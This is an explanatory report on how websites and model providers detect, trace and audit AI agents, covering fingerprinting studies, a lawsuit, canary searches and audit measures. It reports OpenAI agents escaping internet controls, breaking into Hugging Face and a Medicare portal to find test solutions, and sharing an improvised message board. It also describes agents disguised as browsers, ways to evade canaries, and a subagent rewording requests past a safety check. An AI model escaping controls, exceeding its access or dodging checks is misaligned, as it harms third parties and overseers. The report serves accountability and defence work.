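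Only some agents sign their requests. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent sent signature headers to test websites in early 2026. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) names four agents that don't sign theirs: Atlas (also made by OpenAI), Perplexity's Comet, and the open-source agents Browser Use and Skyvern.

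### Agents in a person's own browser

The difference between OpenAI's two products probably has to do with where they run. ChatGPT Agent uses a cloud browser that OpenAI controls, so OpenAI can sign every request. Atlas is a browser that runs on the person's own computer, and both the person and the agent use it. If Atlas signed every request, the website would attribute the person's clicks to the agent as well.

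An ordinary browser wouldn't add an agent's signature to a request or send the agent's delegated token. A browser extension might be able to add the signature, but it would need access to a private key. If the operator stored that key on every customer's computer, a customer or another program could copy it and sign their own requests. The operator could instead keep the key on its own server and sign each request there, but it would then learn which websites the customer visited.

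Meunier and Major warn websites not to draw conclusions from a missing signature. Most web requests have none, so an unsigned request could come from a person, an honest agent or an agent trying to hide. At the accounting website, the bookkeeper and all four agent sessions would probably send unsigned requests.

### Browser and behavioural fingerprints

A website can look for a fingerprint, a combination of details that distinguishes one kind of visitor from another. Some details come from the network connection, such as the visitor's internet address and the way the browser sets up encryption. Others come from the browser, which can report the screen size, the installed fonts and the number of processor cores. A script on the page can also record how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the pointer.

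Fayolle and colleagues sent six AI agents and several older automation tools to websites they had built, and used 1,383 visits to study which details identified the visitor. They then trained a program to classify visitors. It was right 60% of the time when it had only the internet address and 45% when it had only the encryption set-up. With browser properties, it was right 93% of the time, and with all three, 99.3%.

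Cloud agents were the easiest to recognise because they ran in unusual and unchanging environments. ChatGPT Agent always reported 13 processor cores and a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels, a size no other tool in the study reported. Agents on the researchers' own computers had the same internet address as the people using those computers, and often the same encryption set-up.

Wang and colleagues found browser properties less useful. On the same Mac, Atlas, Browser Use and Anthropic's Claude extension produced identical browser fingerprints. Their behaviour was much more distinctive:

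- **Typing.** ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted text into fields. Claude normally filled a field in one step without pressing any keys. Browser Use typed each character, with about five milliseconds between keys. People typed far more slowly and irregularly, and often pressed one key before releasing the last.
- **Pointer.** Every agent's pointer jumped straight to the place it clicked, while people's pointers travelled there along a curve.
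- **Scrolling.** Agents moved the page in sudden jumps. People usually scrolled for longer, and for more varied lengths of time.

Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, add the timing of requests to these features. Their Claude agent worked quickly and at a steady pace, while ChatGPT sent bursts of requests separated by long pauses. Some agents also skipped the last page of the task, which suggests that the order in which a visitor opens pages could help identify the visitor.

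All three studies report almost perfect results when they combine different kinds of evidence:

| Study | Agents | Agent data | Comparison with people | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fayolle and colleagues | 6 | Most of 1,383 visits, which also include older tools and people | The researchers' own browsers on two Linux computers | 99.3% accuracy |
| Wang and colleagues | 7 | 1,000 sessions for each agent | 546 sessions by 56 students | F1 score of 1.00 |
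| Kang and colleagues | 6 | 30 runs for each agent | People who followed the same instructions | 100% accuracy |

An F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms in one number, and 1.00 means that there were neither.

### How far to trust the accuracy figures

These results cover only known agents. Wang and colleagues tested their classifier on new sessions from agents it had been trained on, and they say it is not designed to identify any others. It has to put every visitor into one of eight classes, seven agents and "human", so it would label a new agent as one of those seven or as human. Fayolle and colleagues also used the same tools for training and testing, so neither study provides an error rate for unfamiliar agents.

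The classifier also performs worse on unfamiliar tasks. When Wang and colleagues trained it on shopping and forum tasks and tested it on booking a flight, the F1 score for behaviour alone fell from almost 1.00 to 0.63. Adding browser properties raised it to 0.97. An accounting website would have to collect examples of agents editing supplier records before it could rely on behaviour to identify them.

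The evidence about real people is limited. Wang and colleagues set aside a fifth of their sessions for testing, including about 109 human sessions if the split was even. The classifier with all the features got every human session right, but a classifier that wrongly flagged 2.7% of people would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of making no mistakes in 109 sessions. On a website with 10,000 human visits a day, that error rate would mean about 270 false alarms a day. The participants were all undergraduates at one university, so the study can't show how the classifier would treat someone who uses a screen reader or types with one hand.

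An agent's fingerprint can also change while its name stays the same. Wang and colleagues saw ChatGPT Agent paste its text, but the ChatGPT agent that Kang and colleagues tested typed one character at a time. The two teams may have tested different software under the same name. Instructions can also change the fingerprint. Claude switched from filling fields in one step to pressing keys when Wang and colleagues asked it to type.

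A website often needs to recognise an agent before the agent has done much. Kang and colleagues' classifier had an F1 score of only a little over 0.6 after three requests. Wang and colleagues' classifier, using all its features, took about a minute to reach its best performance. That is soon enough to interrupt a long task, but an agent could change a supplier's bank details in less time.

In the bookkeeper's case, all five candidates may use one browser on one computer, so they would share the same network and browser details and only their behaviour could distinguish them. Suppose a script on the accounting page recorded that the new account number appeared without any key presses and that the pointer then jumped to "Save". That would be reasonable evidence that an agent made the change, although people also paste account numbers. If the two companies' agents fill in forms differently,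 the recording might also show which company's agent it was. It probably wouldn't distinguish the records subagent from the invoice subagent, because the same software clicks for both. The researchers recorded people and agents separately, so their results don't show how well a classifier would do when a person and an agent take turns in one session.

### Why operators stay silent

Companies that sell bot detection report that most agents don't identify themselves. One of them, Arkose Labs, reports that 97.7% of the agent sessions it considered legitimate carried no verified disclosure of what the agent was or whom it represented (cited in Stojan, 2026, *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*). Arkose itself decided which sessions came from agents and which of those were legitimate, and it benefits if websites think they need bot detection. In an earlier Arkose survey of 300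 business leaders, only 26% were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident.

Operators also have a practical reason not to disclose, because websites may block agents that identify themselves and admit those that don't. Wang and colleagues turned on the free controls that Cloudflare, a large web security company, offers against AI bots, and sent all seven agents to their website. Six completed their tasks. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, a Meta-owned agent listed in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots. Wang and colleagues think Cloudflare probably recognised Manus because it had identified itself.

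### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon has sued Perplexity over an agent that Amazon says hid its identity. The agent is part of Perplexity's Comet browser and can log in to a person's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued after demanding in November 2025 that Perplexity keep the agent out of its store. According to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, Amazon says the two companies agreed in 2024 to pause agentic shopping. It accuses Perplexity of then bringing the feature back and disguising the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser.

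Amazon argues that this was covert access to its customers' private accounts, that it created security risks, and that Perplexity ignored repeated requests to stop. Perplexity sees the suit as an attempt to keep out agents that don't look at ads, and defends people's right to choose whatever AI they want, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Both companies have a commercial interest in their positions, since Amazon sells the ads an agent would skip and Perplexity's agent is more useful if stores can't block it.

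In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily barred Perplexity's Comet agent from Amazon, after finding strong evidence that the company had broken a federal anti-hacking law. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned that order in August. It held that the user, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers, because Comet shops on Amazon only at a user's direction. The court added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reported.

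The appeals court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Perplexity's agent can therefore shop on Amazon for now. The appeal concerned only the temporary ban, so Amazon can still argue its full case in the lower court.

The ruling leaves open whether an agent should have to identify itself. The court decided who probably accessed Amazon under one statute, and a company could comply with that statute and still make its agent look like a person. Under the court's reasoning, a log entry that names only the bookkeeper may correctly identify who, legally, accessed the accounting website. But an investigator would still need to know which of the four agent sessions to stop.

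### The privacy objection

Amazon wants to know when an agent is using its store. Flanagan is concerned about what else websites could learn. A person may use an agent because a disability makes websites hard to navigate, so just declaring the agent could hint at the disability. Someone else may want an agent's help looking for work without their current clients finding out.

An agent's requests can also reveal more about a person than the person's own clicks do. Flanagan compares visiting several airline websites with asking an agent to find a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets the person to a job interview without their employer knowing. If the airline, a clinic and a recruiter all received the same identifier, they could combine what they knew about the person.

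Flanagan accepts that liability is a good reason to identify an agent, especially when it does something consequential, such as changing bank details. But a website that only wants to limit its traffic doesn't need to know whom an agent serves. A service can also sometimes check that an agent has permission without knowing the name of the person who granted it.

The simplest way to protect the user is to identify only the operator, as Web Bot Auth does. If thousands of customers share a key, the website can't tell them apart. The protection is weaker for a small firm that runs its own agent, because the address in the header would identify the firm. Identifying only the operator also makes attribution harder, since a website that wanted to trace one customer's agent would have to ask the operator.

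For more detail, the operator could give each agent a pseudonym, a random identifier that differs from one website to the next. The accounting website would recognise the agent when it returned and could block it without affecting other customers, but it couldn't match its records with a bank's. The operator would keep a list linking each pseudonym to a customer and could disclose an entry after a crime or a court order. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* requires two links, and this arrangement would separate them. The website could verify which agent acted, and the operator could establish whom it acted for. Customers would have to trust the operator, which would know all the websites their agents visited, and investigators would depend on it to keep the list.

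Selective disclosure would let an agent prove one fact without revealing others. An employer might issue a credential with several signed statements, such as the employee's name, department and permissions. The agent could then show the accounting website only that it acts for someone who is allowed to edit suppliers. Prasad and colleagues apply a similar idea to chains of agents, using tokens that reveal part of the chain. A few facts that are harmless on their own may still identify the user when a website combines them. Selective disclosure can also make investigations harder, because the website can't give investigators a name it never received.

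Web Bot Auth provides neither. Meunier and Major leave anonymous authentication out of the protocol and advise operators against using it if they don't want to identify their agents.

The objection is weaker on a website where the person has already signed in. The accounting website can already identify the bookkeeper, and it could distinguish the four agent sessions if each sent a random number valid only on that site. This would reveal that the bookkeeper uses agents and how many are running, but nothing about activity elsewhere.

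Fingerprinting reduces privacy, even for people who never use an agent, because a website has to record everyone's typing and pointer movements to recognise an agent's. Kang and colleagues cite research by Crichton and colleagues in which users lost 78–85% of their anonymity within the first minute of a new browsing session. If websites shared such fingerprints, they could link an agent's visits even if it used a different pseudonym on each site.

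## Tracing an unlabelled agent through the model provider's logs

An agent that sends no signature and uses a borrowed login may still leave a record in its model provider's logs, but someone has to connect that record to the harm. In two incidents in 2026, OpenAI took ten days in one case and about eight weeks in the other to discover that its own agents were responsible.

### The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents

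Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Staff reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). They could identify which credentials the agents had touched, but not which model the agents used. It might have been a hosted model or an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run privately.

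The agents belonged to OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they were taking part in internal cybersecurity tests when they got around the controls that kept them off the internet. Some then looked for solutions to the tests on other companies' systems. In its technical report, OpenAI explains how the two companies made the connection:

1. **17 July.** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.
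2. **19 July.** A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own research systems. Nothing yet linked this to Hugging Face.
3. **20 July.** OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Its own investigation had also turned up the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.

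The credentials were useful because both companies had a record of them. Before that, as *Who Owns This Agent?* points out, Hugging Face had no standard way to tell from the attack traffic that it should contact OpenAI.

OpenAI had some of the evidence by late May, when one of its teams noticed that an agent was using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know about the message board or understand its significance.

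Identifying the provider still left many agents to sort through. An independent review by the research institute METR found that roughly 700 agents had directly attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

In the other incident, on 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government is investigating why its systems missed the breach. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

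OpenAI discovered in mid-August that its agent had got into a Medicare portal in June, while reviewing older training and testing activity because of the Hugging Face attack. It emailed the Australian government on 10 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | 10–13 July | 18 June |
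| Victim noticed | By 16 July | Only after OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI identified its agents | 20 July | Mid-August |
| OpenAI contacted the victim about them | 20 July | 10 September |
| Delay in identifying the agents | Ten days | About eight weeks |
| Delay in reporting | None | Nearly four weeks |

Better tracing could shorten the delay in identifying an agent, but not the delay in reporting it. OpenAI says it sent the email late because it wanted to finish its investigation first, and it accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. There were also delays in Australia. According to press reports cited in Bot Mutiny, OpenAI wrote to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and the agency responsible didn't ask OpenAI for details until 22 September.

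These agents ran code and sent web requests rather than clicking on a person's desktop. OpenAI also ran them itself, so it had no customer to identify. A computer-use agent usually belongs to a customer, whom the provider would also have to identify, but the victim and the provider would start with the same problem as in this case.

### What the victim and the provider can see

At 14:07 the accounting website recorded a change to a supplier's bank details. At about the same time, a model provider logged a call in which its model received a screenshot of the supplier's page and returned an instruction to click. The website's operators can't tell which provider to contact, and the call doesn't show the provider whether the click did any harm, or even whether the agent's software carried it out.

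*Who Owns This Agent?* describes the evidence as split between the victim and the model provider. The victim has records of the agent's actions, its network traffic and the accounts it used on the victim's service. The provider has the model's inputs and outputs, the time, the session and the customer account. If the victim asked a provider for "the session that clicked Save at 14:07", the provider might have thousands of possible sessions and no way to narrow them down.

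Investigators can already trace an unlabelled agent using records from several companies, payment trails and court orders. The paper accepts that these methods work for individual incidents, but warns that agents will cause incidents faster than people can investigate them one at a time.

### How a canary search works

In the paper's method, an investigator plants a distinctive signal, called a canary, in content that the agent will read. The agent's software passes the content to the model, so the provider can search its logs for the canary and find the customer's account beside it.

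Suppose the forged invoice in the bookkeeper's case came from a scammer's agent, which also answers emails about it. The firm reports the agent to the police, who take over the correspondence. The search would go like this:

1. The police draw up a list of signals that would look natural in an email about an invoice.
2. They choose some of these at random and keep the choice secret.
3. They write a reply that contains the chosen signals.
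4. They note when the agent reads the reply and set a short period around that time, to allow for delays and inaccurate clocks.
5. They send the signals and the period to each provider that takes part in the scheme.
6. Each provider searches the sessions that were active in that period and ranks those that contain enough of the signals.
7. The provider reviews the matches. It can warn or suspend a customer, or give the police the customer's details if the law requires it.

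If the police can't write to the agent, they have to guess where it will go next and leave the canary there, perhaps in a file it is likely to open. If they guess wrong, the agent never reads the canary and the search finds nothing.

The provider searches its own logs, so the police don't see other customers' sessions. Ordinary users also don't have to register their agents or send an identifier to every website, which avoids some of the privacy problems of permanent identifiers.

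### Exact strings and semantic canaries

The simplest canary is an exact string, such as the made-up reference code RMA-7T4Q19. A random code is so unlikely to appear in another session that one match is normally enough to identify the right one. Searching for it also takes little compute, because the provider only has to check sessions from a short period.

An investigator may not need to plant anything, because the researchers also count any long text that the agent read, if no other session in the period contained it. The supplier's record at 14:07 might qualify, since few other sessions would have contained that supplier's name, address and old bank details together. This matters for one-off mistakes, where the agent has finished by the time anyone notices, but it works only if the provider still has the logs.

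Exact strings are easily garbled or lost, even when nobody is trying to hide. A voice agent may mishear a code, and other agents summarise a page before the model reads it. A semantic canary uses meaning, style or structure, such as a caller's mood or the layout of a web page. It can survive rewording, but because the wording can change, the provider needs a trained classifier to find it.

One semantic signal can't identify a session, because many people write angry emails. The provider therefore looks for a combination. If *K* is the secret set of *k* signals and *S* is the set of signals the classifier finds in a session, the session matches when:

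|*S* ∩ *K*| ≥ *m*

With *k* = 5 and *m* = 3, a session matches if it contains at least three of the five chosen signals. A higher *m* produces fewer false matches but misses more of the sessions that read the canary. Keeping the choice secret makes the signals harder to avoid, because a scammer who obtained the full list of 30 still wouldn't know which of the 142,506 possible sets of five the police had used.

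### Tests on conversations, web pages and cyber agents

The researchers tested the method in three settings. For conversations, they generated 200,000 synthetic chats with a small language model and rewrote one user message for each signal. For the web, they planted signals in the code of 10,000 real pages. For hacking, they used an agent that tried to solve 15 puzzles by reading responses from a web server.

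Exact strings worked almost perfectly when the agent's operator didn't try to remove them. The researchers recovered every reference code they had put in a conversation and every random identifier they had put in a puzzle server's response. On web pages, the result depended on how the agent's software prepared the page for the model. The researchers report on eight visible strings, the best of 30. Simple extraction kept nearly all of them. When a language model did the extraction, each string still got through more than 60% of the time.

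Semantic canaries involved more of a compromise. These are the main results with five signals and no attempt at evasion:

| Setting | What the model read | Signals needed | Marked sessions detected | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Chat text | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Web | Page code (HTML) | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Cyber agent | Web server responses | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

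The false-positive rate is the share of unmarked sessions that matched. It is least certain for the cyber agent because the researchers had only 150 unmarked sessions, so one false match changes the rate by about 0.7 percentage points. They also acknowledge that they chose one of the detector's settings for those sessions after seeing the results.

Length may have improved the web and cyber results. The marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, and the researchers didn't compare examples of equal length. A longer text gives a classifier more chances to find each signal, whether or not someone planted it, so long unmarked sessions might produce more false matches than the table suggests.

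The researchers don't report this problem for conversations, where they had far more unmarked examples. But those conversations all came from one small model and covered everyday requests for help. Real customers' sessions are much more varied, and some contain hours of work.

### How many innocent sessions would match

A low false-positive rate can still produce a long list of suspects. If 10,000 unmarked sessions were active during the search period, the expected number of false candidates would be 10,000 multiplied by the rate:

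| Setting | Signals needed | Detection rate | False-positive rate | False candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 150 |
| Conversations | 6 of 9 | 79.0% | 0.20% | 20 |
| Web | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 1,060 |
| Web | 5 of 5 | 86.3% | 2.0% | 200 |
| Web | 6 of 7 | 76.7% | 0.23% | 23 |

For conversations, the looser rule would almost always find the scammer's session but would list it with about 150 innocent ones. The stricter rule would cut that number to about 20 but would miss the scammer's session 21% of the time. The researchers expect providers to review the listed sessions by hand, which their staff could do for 20 sessions.

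A shorter search period would reduce the false candidates in proportion. With 1,000 unmarked sessions, the stricter rule would produce about two.

The police could also write to the scammer's agent again with a new set of signals and look for accounts that matched both times. Under the looser rule for conversations, the expected number of false candidates would fall from 150 to about two (10,000 × 0.015 × 0.015), and the chance of detecting the scammer both times would still be about 93%. The estimate of two false candidates is optimistic because it assumes that each innocent account has one session in each period and that its two results are independent. A customer whose agents often have conversations like the scammer's could easily match twice.

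### Operators who try to avoid detection

A scammer has good reason to keep canaries out of the provider's logs. Exact strings offer little protection against this, because any rewording can remove them. The researchers therefore tested semantic canaries against operators with different amounts of knowledge. They used the same rules as in the table of main results:

| Setting | No evasion | Operator doesn't know the list of signals | Operator knows the list |
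|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% |
| Web | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Cyber agent | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% |

The list matters most in conversations, where a signal may appear in only one message. A web page usually repeats its purpose in headings, menus and text, so if an operator changes one of these, the classifier can still find the others. Adding signals helps in conversations, but the results in this table are less encouraging for tracing a determined scammer than the 96.4% figure.

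The researchers argue that evading detection makes the agent less effective, because the signals are part of what it needs to understand. Their evidence is mixed. In conversations with nine signals, operators who knew the list lost more than a quarter of the names and numbers in the messages. When the operator tried to evade detection, the cyber agent's success rate fell from 39% to 17% with six signals and from 31% to 9% with seven. With five signals, however, it rose slightly, from 21% to 25%. That comparison used only 28 sessions, so the difference may be chance. The researchers also measured the loss of names and numbers with nine signals, not five, so that result doesn't show how much an operator would lose by reducing detection to 19.2%.

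An operator who knew the list and the matching rule, but not the secret choice, could avoid every match by refusing all content that might contain enough signals. Under the stricter rule for conversations, the operator would also discard 84% of unmarked conversations. The figures were about 46% for web pages and 43% for the cyber agent. A scammer who depends on hundreds of conversations would lose most of their victims, but someone with a single valuable target might accept that and try again later.

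### Agents that see only screenshots

The models in the three settings read chat text, page code and server responses, all of which reach a provider as text. Many computer-use agents send screenshots instead, so the published detection rates don't apply to them.

A screenshot wouldn't show a string planted in a page's hidden code. It would show a visible reference code, but a text search of the provider's logs wouldn't find the code inside an image. The provider would first have to extract the text from every screenshot taken during the search period, and small or blurred characters could cause mistakes. Layout and page type might still be easy to recognize in a screenshot, but the provider would need a classifier that works on images, and someone would have to measure its error rate. Agents that read the structure of buttons and fields should be closer to the tested settings, because that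 structure is text.

The accounting website could get around the problem by making the agent type the canary. The site could display a random code and require the user to enter it before changing a supplier's bank details. The model would read the code from the screenshot and reply with a text request to type it. The provider could then search for the code in the model's outputs, which the paper assumes it logs along with the inputs. If the site did this for every change of bank details, the code from 14:07 would already exist when the bookkeeper discovered the mistake. People would have to type the code too, but this would be a small nuisance for such an important change.

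A match also identifies a session that read the canary, which may not be the one that caused the damage. If the canary was in the forged invoice, the invoice subagent would match. The orchestrator and the records subagent might match too if the agents passed the text to one another, and the provider would still have to determine which of the three clicked "Save". This would have been much harder at Hugging Face, where the agents shared files and messages. A canary planted on one of the company's servers could have reached sessions that never accessed that server.

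### Why a watermark doesn't identify the account

Providers can also watermark the text a model writes, by adding a statistical pattern to its choice of words that a detector can look for later. The scammer's emails would then already carry the provider's mark, which might seem to make canaries unnecessary.

A watermark shows at best which model wrote the text, since the same pattern would appear in every customer's output. Model fingerprinting, which identifies a model from its answers to test questions, has the same limit. Only the provider's records link a session to an account, so the provider needs something that distinguishes one session from the rest. A canary does this because the investigator chooses it and sends it to one agent at a known time.

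A provider could in principle give every customer a different watermark, but this wouldn't help much with a computer-use agent, because a click contains no text to mark. The new account number at 14:07 couldn't carry a watermark either, since the agent had to copy the digits exactly. For longer text such as emails, *Who Owns This Agent?* notes that paraphrasing can destroy the word patterns that most watermarks use.

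### When a search fails or finds the wrong person

A canary search only works if a provider has logs to search. If a scammer runs an open-weight model on their own computers, no outside company has a record of the calls. The search can still work for an open-weight model hosted by another company, because that company can link calls to an account. In July, Hugging Face didn't know which kind of model it was dealing with, so it could have asked every provider and still learned nothing.

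Providers also have to cooperate. The victim usually doesn't know which provider to ask, so a search that leaves out a large one may miss the agent. Each provider must keep suitable records, run the classifier and report the result honestly, and the researchers assume that it will. That assumption is weakest in cases like the two OpenAI incidents, where the company searching the logs would be investigating itself. Its search would also have to include internal research, because neither incident involved a customer's account.

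People have to notice an agent before they can ask the provider to search its logs for it. Hugging Face detected its intruders and might have been able to plant a searchable string while they were still active. The Australian government had no reason to look for an agent until OpenAI emailed it, and only OpenAI's review of its own records revealed the access.

Customers who match by chance face the greatest danger. If a provider suspended every account on a list of 150 false candidates, it could stop the work of many innocent businesses to catch one scammer. The researchers recommend that providers accept requests only from authorised organisations, record each request, and review the matches before acting. They also advise making the matching rule stricter when a mistake would cause more harm. A false match does little harm if it leads to a closer look at the logs, but a match that could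 lead to a police visit should require much stronger evidence.

Even a correct match can lead to someone who did nothing wrong. If investigators traced the 14:07 change through the provider's logs, they would find the account of the bookkeeper or of the company that supplies the bookkeeper's agent. The person who forged the invoice might have no account with that provider. The match would still be useful, because the provider could warn the account's owner that the agent was following a stranger's instructions.

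## What an audit record must contain to reconstruct an agent's actions

Searching a provider's logs can identify the right account, but the account's owner still has to find out what the agent did. Finding out depends on the audit record, a stored history of the agent's actions that someone else can inspect later.

### Copilot Studio's session replay

Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, keeps a detailed record of computer use. The feature left preview in May 2026, according to Collab365's *Computer-using agents add a new audit surface for admins*. A reviewer can step through a run as a series of screenshots, and Microsoft lists the details that accompany them:

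| Part of the record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Session replay | Screenshots in order |
| Activity | Each action's type, coordinates and time, the user context, and a screenshot |
| Summary | Instructions, inputs, duration, number of actions, number of times the agent turned to a person, and the computer's name and login |
| Resources | Websites and desktop apps the agent used, and the credentials it used to reach them |

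Suppose the bookkeeper's records subagent was a Copilot Studio agent. The record for 14:07 would contain a click, its coordinates and a screenshot of the page, so an investigator could check whether the click landed on "Save" and whether the new account number was in the field. The inputs might also show whether the subagent received the number or found it itself.

In a similar example from Microsoft, an agent makes an unexpected update and nobody knows whether it misread the screen, clicked the wrong control or met a hidden pop-up. The replay should usually show which of these happened, but it consists of still pictures, so it could miss a pop-up that opened and closed between two of them.

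The replay covers only Copilot Studio's own runs. If the second company's agent changed the bank details, the investigator would find no matching click in the replay. That would help clear the records subagent but wouldn't identify the other agent. If the invoice subagent ran in a different product, the replay wouldn't show the forged invoice either.

The credentials in the record can also be misleading. According to Microsoft's preview documentation, an agent uses its builder's credentials unless the builder chooses otherwise, so anyone using a shared agent can act with the builder's access. If the bookkeeper built the agent and a trainee ran it, the login would be the bookkeeper's. Copilot Studio links each run to the person who started it, so the investigator should check who that was as well as whose login was used.

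The detailed logs may also be gone before anyone investigates. Copilot Studio deletes them after seven days by default, although an administrator can keep them forever. A supplier who normally waits 30 days for payment wouldn't complain about missing money until long after the seven days had passed. The investigator might still find screenshots and a basic log in the agent's transcript, which Copilot Studio stores separately from the logs it deletes after seven days.

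### Five requirements for an audit

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out what a record needs before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict. They list five "dimensions":

| Dimension | Auditor's question | Evidence needed for the 14:07 change |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The click, the supplier, and the old and new account numbers |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Failed attempts, retries and approvals |
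| Policy checkability | Did it follow the rules? | Whatever the firm's rules refer to, such as a second person's approval |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The chain from the records subagent to the bookkeeper |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Protection against later changes |

Nian and colleagues measure action recoverability by the share of relevant actions that appear in the record and the share of necessary details that survive for each one. A log that contained only "tool called" for every click would score 100% on the first measure and close to zero on the second.

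An audit record needs to show what led up to an action, because the same click can end two very different runs. Suppose the records subagent tried to save the new account number, a safety check blocked it, and the subagent reworded its request until the check allowed it. A log of only the successful attempt would make this look like routine work.

Checking a rule for policy checkability has three possible outcomes: the agent complied, the agent broke the rule, or the record is insufficient to tell. If the firm requires a second person to approve changes to bank details and the log has no field for approvals, the auditor can't tell whether anyone followed the rule, however many clicks the log contains. Copilot Studio's count of how often the agent turned to a person wouldn't be enough, because it doesn't show what the person approved.

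Nian and colleagues compared earlier approaches to safety testing, monitoring and accountability against the five dimensions and found that none covered all five. Only two protected their records against tampering. Nian and colleagues have no formal proof that five dimensions are enough, and they don't say what scores a firm should aim for.

### Attribution Completeness and Attribution Chain Depth

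Two of the measures concern attribution. For each action, the true chain runs from the agent or tool that carried it out back to the original principal. The recovered chain starts at the same agent or tool and stops at the first missing link.

**Attribution Completeness (AC)** is the share of relevant actions whose whole chain an auditor can recover. **Attribution Chain Depth (ACD)** is the average length of the recovered chains. If there are *n* relevant actions, ρ(sᵢ) is the true chain for action sᵢ, and ρ̂(sᵢ) is the recovered one, then:

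AC = (number of actions where |ρ̂(sᵢ)| = |ρ(sᵢ)|) ÷ *n*

ACD = (|ρ̂(s₁)| + |ρ̂(s₂)| + … + |ρ̂(sₙ)|) ÷ *n*

Here is an invented log of five actions on the bookkeeper's computer:

| Time | Action | True chain | Names in the log | Links recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:03 | Opened an invoice | Invoice subagent → orchestrator → bookkeeper | All three | 3 of 3 |
| 14:05 | Started the records subagent | Orchestrator → bookkeeper | Both | 2 of 2 |
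| 14:06 | Typed an account number | Records subagent → orchestrator → bookkeeper | Records subagent and bookkeeper | 1 of 3 |
| 14:07 | Clicked "Save" | Records subagent → orchestrator → bookkeeper | Bookkeeper | 0 of 3 |
| 14:12 | Matched a payment | Second company's agent → bookkeeper | Both | 2 of 2 |

Three of the five chains are complete, so AC is 3 ÷ 5, or 60%. ACD is (3 + 2 + 1 + 0 + 2) ÷ 5, or 1.6. With a perfect log, ACD would be 2.6.

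The 14:07 entry scores zero, even though it contains a correct name, because the chain starts with the agent that clicked and the log doesn't identify that agent. The accounting website's audit trail has the same gap, since it records only the bookkeeper's name. The 14:06 entry includes both ends of the chain but not the orchestrator in the middle, so only the first link counts.

Both measures treat every action as equally important. If the log had 1,000 actions and the only incomplete chain belonged to the change of bank details, AC would be 99.9%, but the firm still could not explain the one action that mattered. It would be sensible to calculate AC separately for actions that can cause serious harm.

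An auditor also needs the true chain to calculate AC, so the measure works only in tests, because in a real investigation the auditor is still trying to find that chain. A firm could run its agents on a practice copy of the accounts, with known assignments, and see how many chains it can recover from its logs.

A complete chain for the 14:07 click wouldn't lead to the forged invoice, and neither would the parent links in a trace. For such cases, Nian and colleagues suggest replacing the chain with a network that has a link wherever one agent's output influenced another's action. The network would connect the two subagents if the log showed what each one relied on.

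### Tests of logging and recovery

Nian and colleagues support their case with three sets of results, all from tools they developed themselves.

Agent Audit, a scanner that looks for weaknesses in agent code before the agent runs, examined six well-known open-source agent projects. It produced 617 security findings and rated 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. Because these findings concern security, they are only indirect evidence that the projects would produce poor audit records. The count may also be too high, since only 134 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. When a later version scanned OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, it automatically classified 615 of its 680 findings as likely false positives.

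The second tool, Aegis, checks each request from a model before any software carries it out. It blocked all 48 of the researchers' prepared attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless requests. The check added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per request, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of requests. Models typically take one to 30 seconds to respond, so a user wouldn't notice the delay.

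These results are good evidence that a firm can keep a detailed, protected log without slowing its agents down, at least when the log contains text. Saving a screenshot with every click would take longer. Aegis also records which agent made the request and in which session, but only part of the chain of delegation that led to it. It might therefore capture the 14:07 click in full without recording that the orchestrator had assigned the job.

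The third method is meant to recover attribution after the logs are gone. It adds a hidden statistical pattern to each agent's writing, so an auditor with the keys can work out which agent wrote which part of a shared text. With four to six agents, it attributed 82–87% of the text correctly. When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, its attribution score was only 21–24%, though the comparison methods scored at most 4%. Like a watermark, this pattern can't be added to a click.

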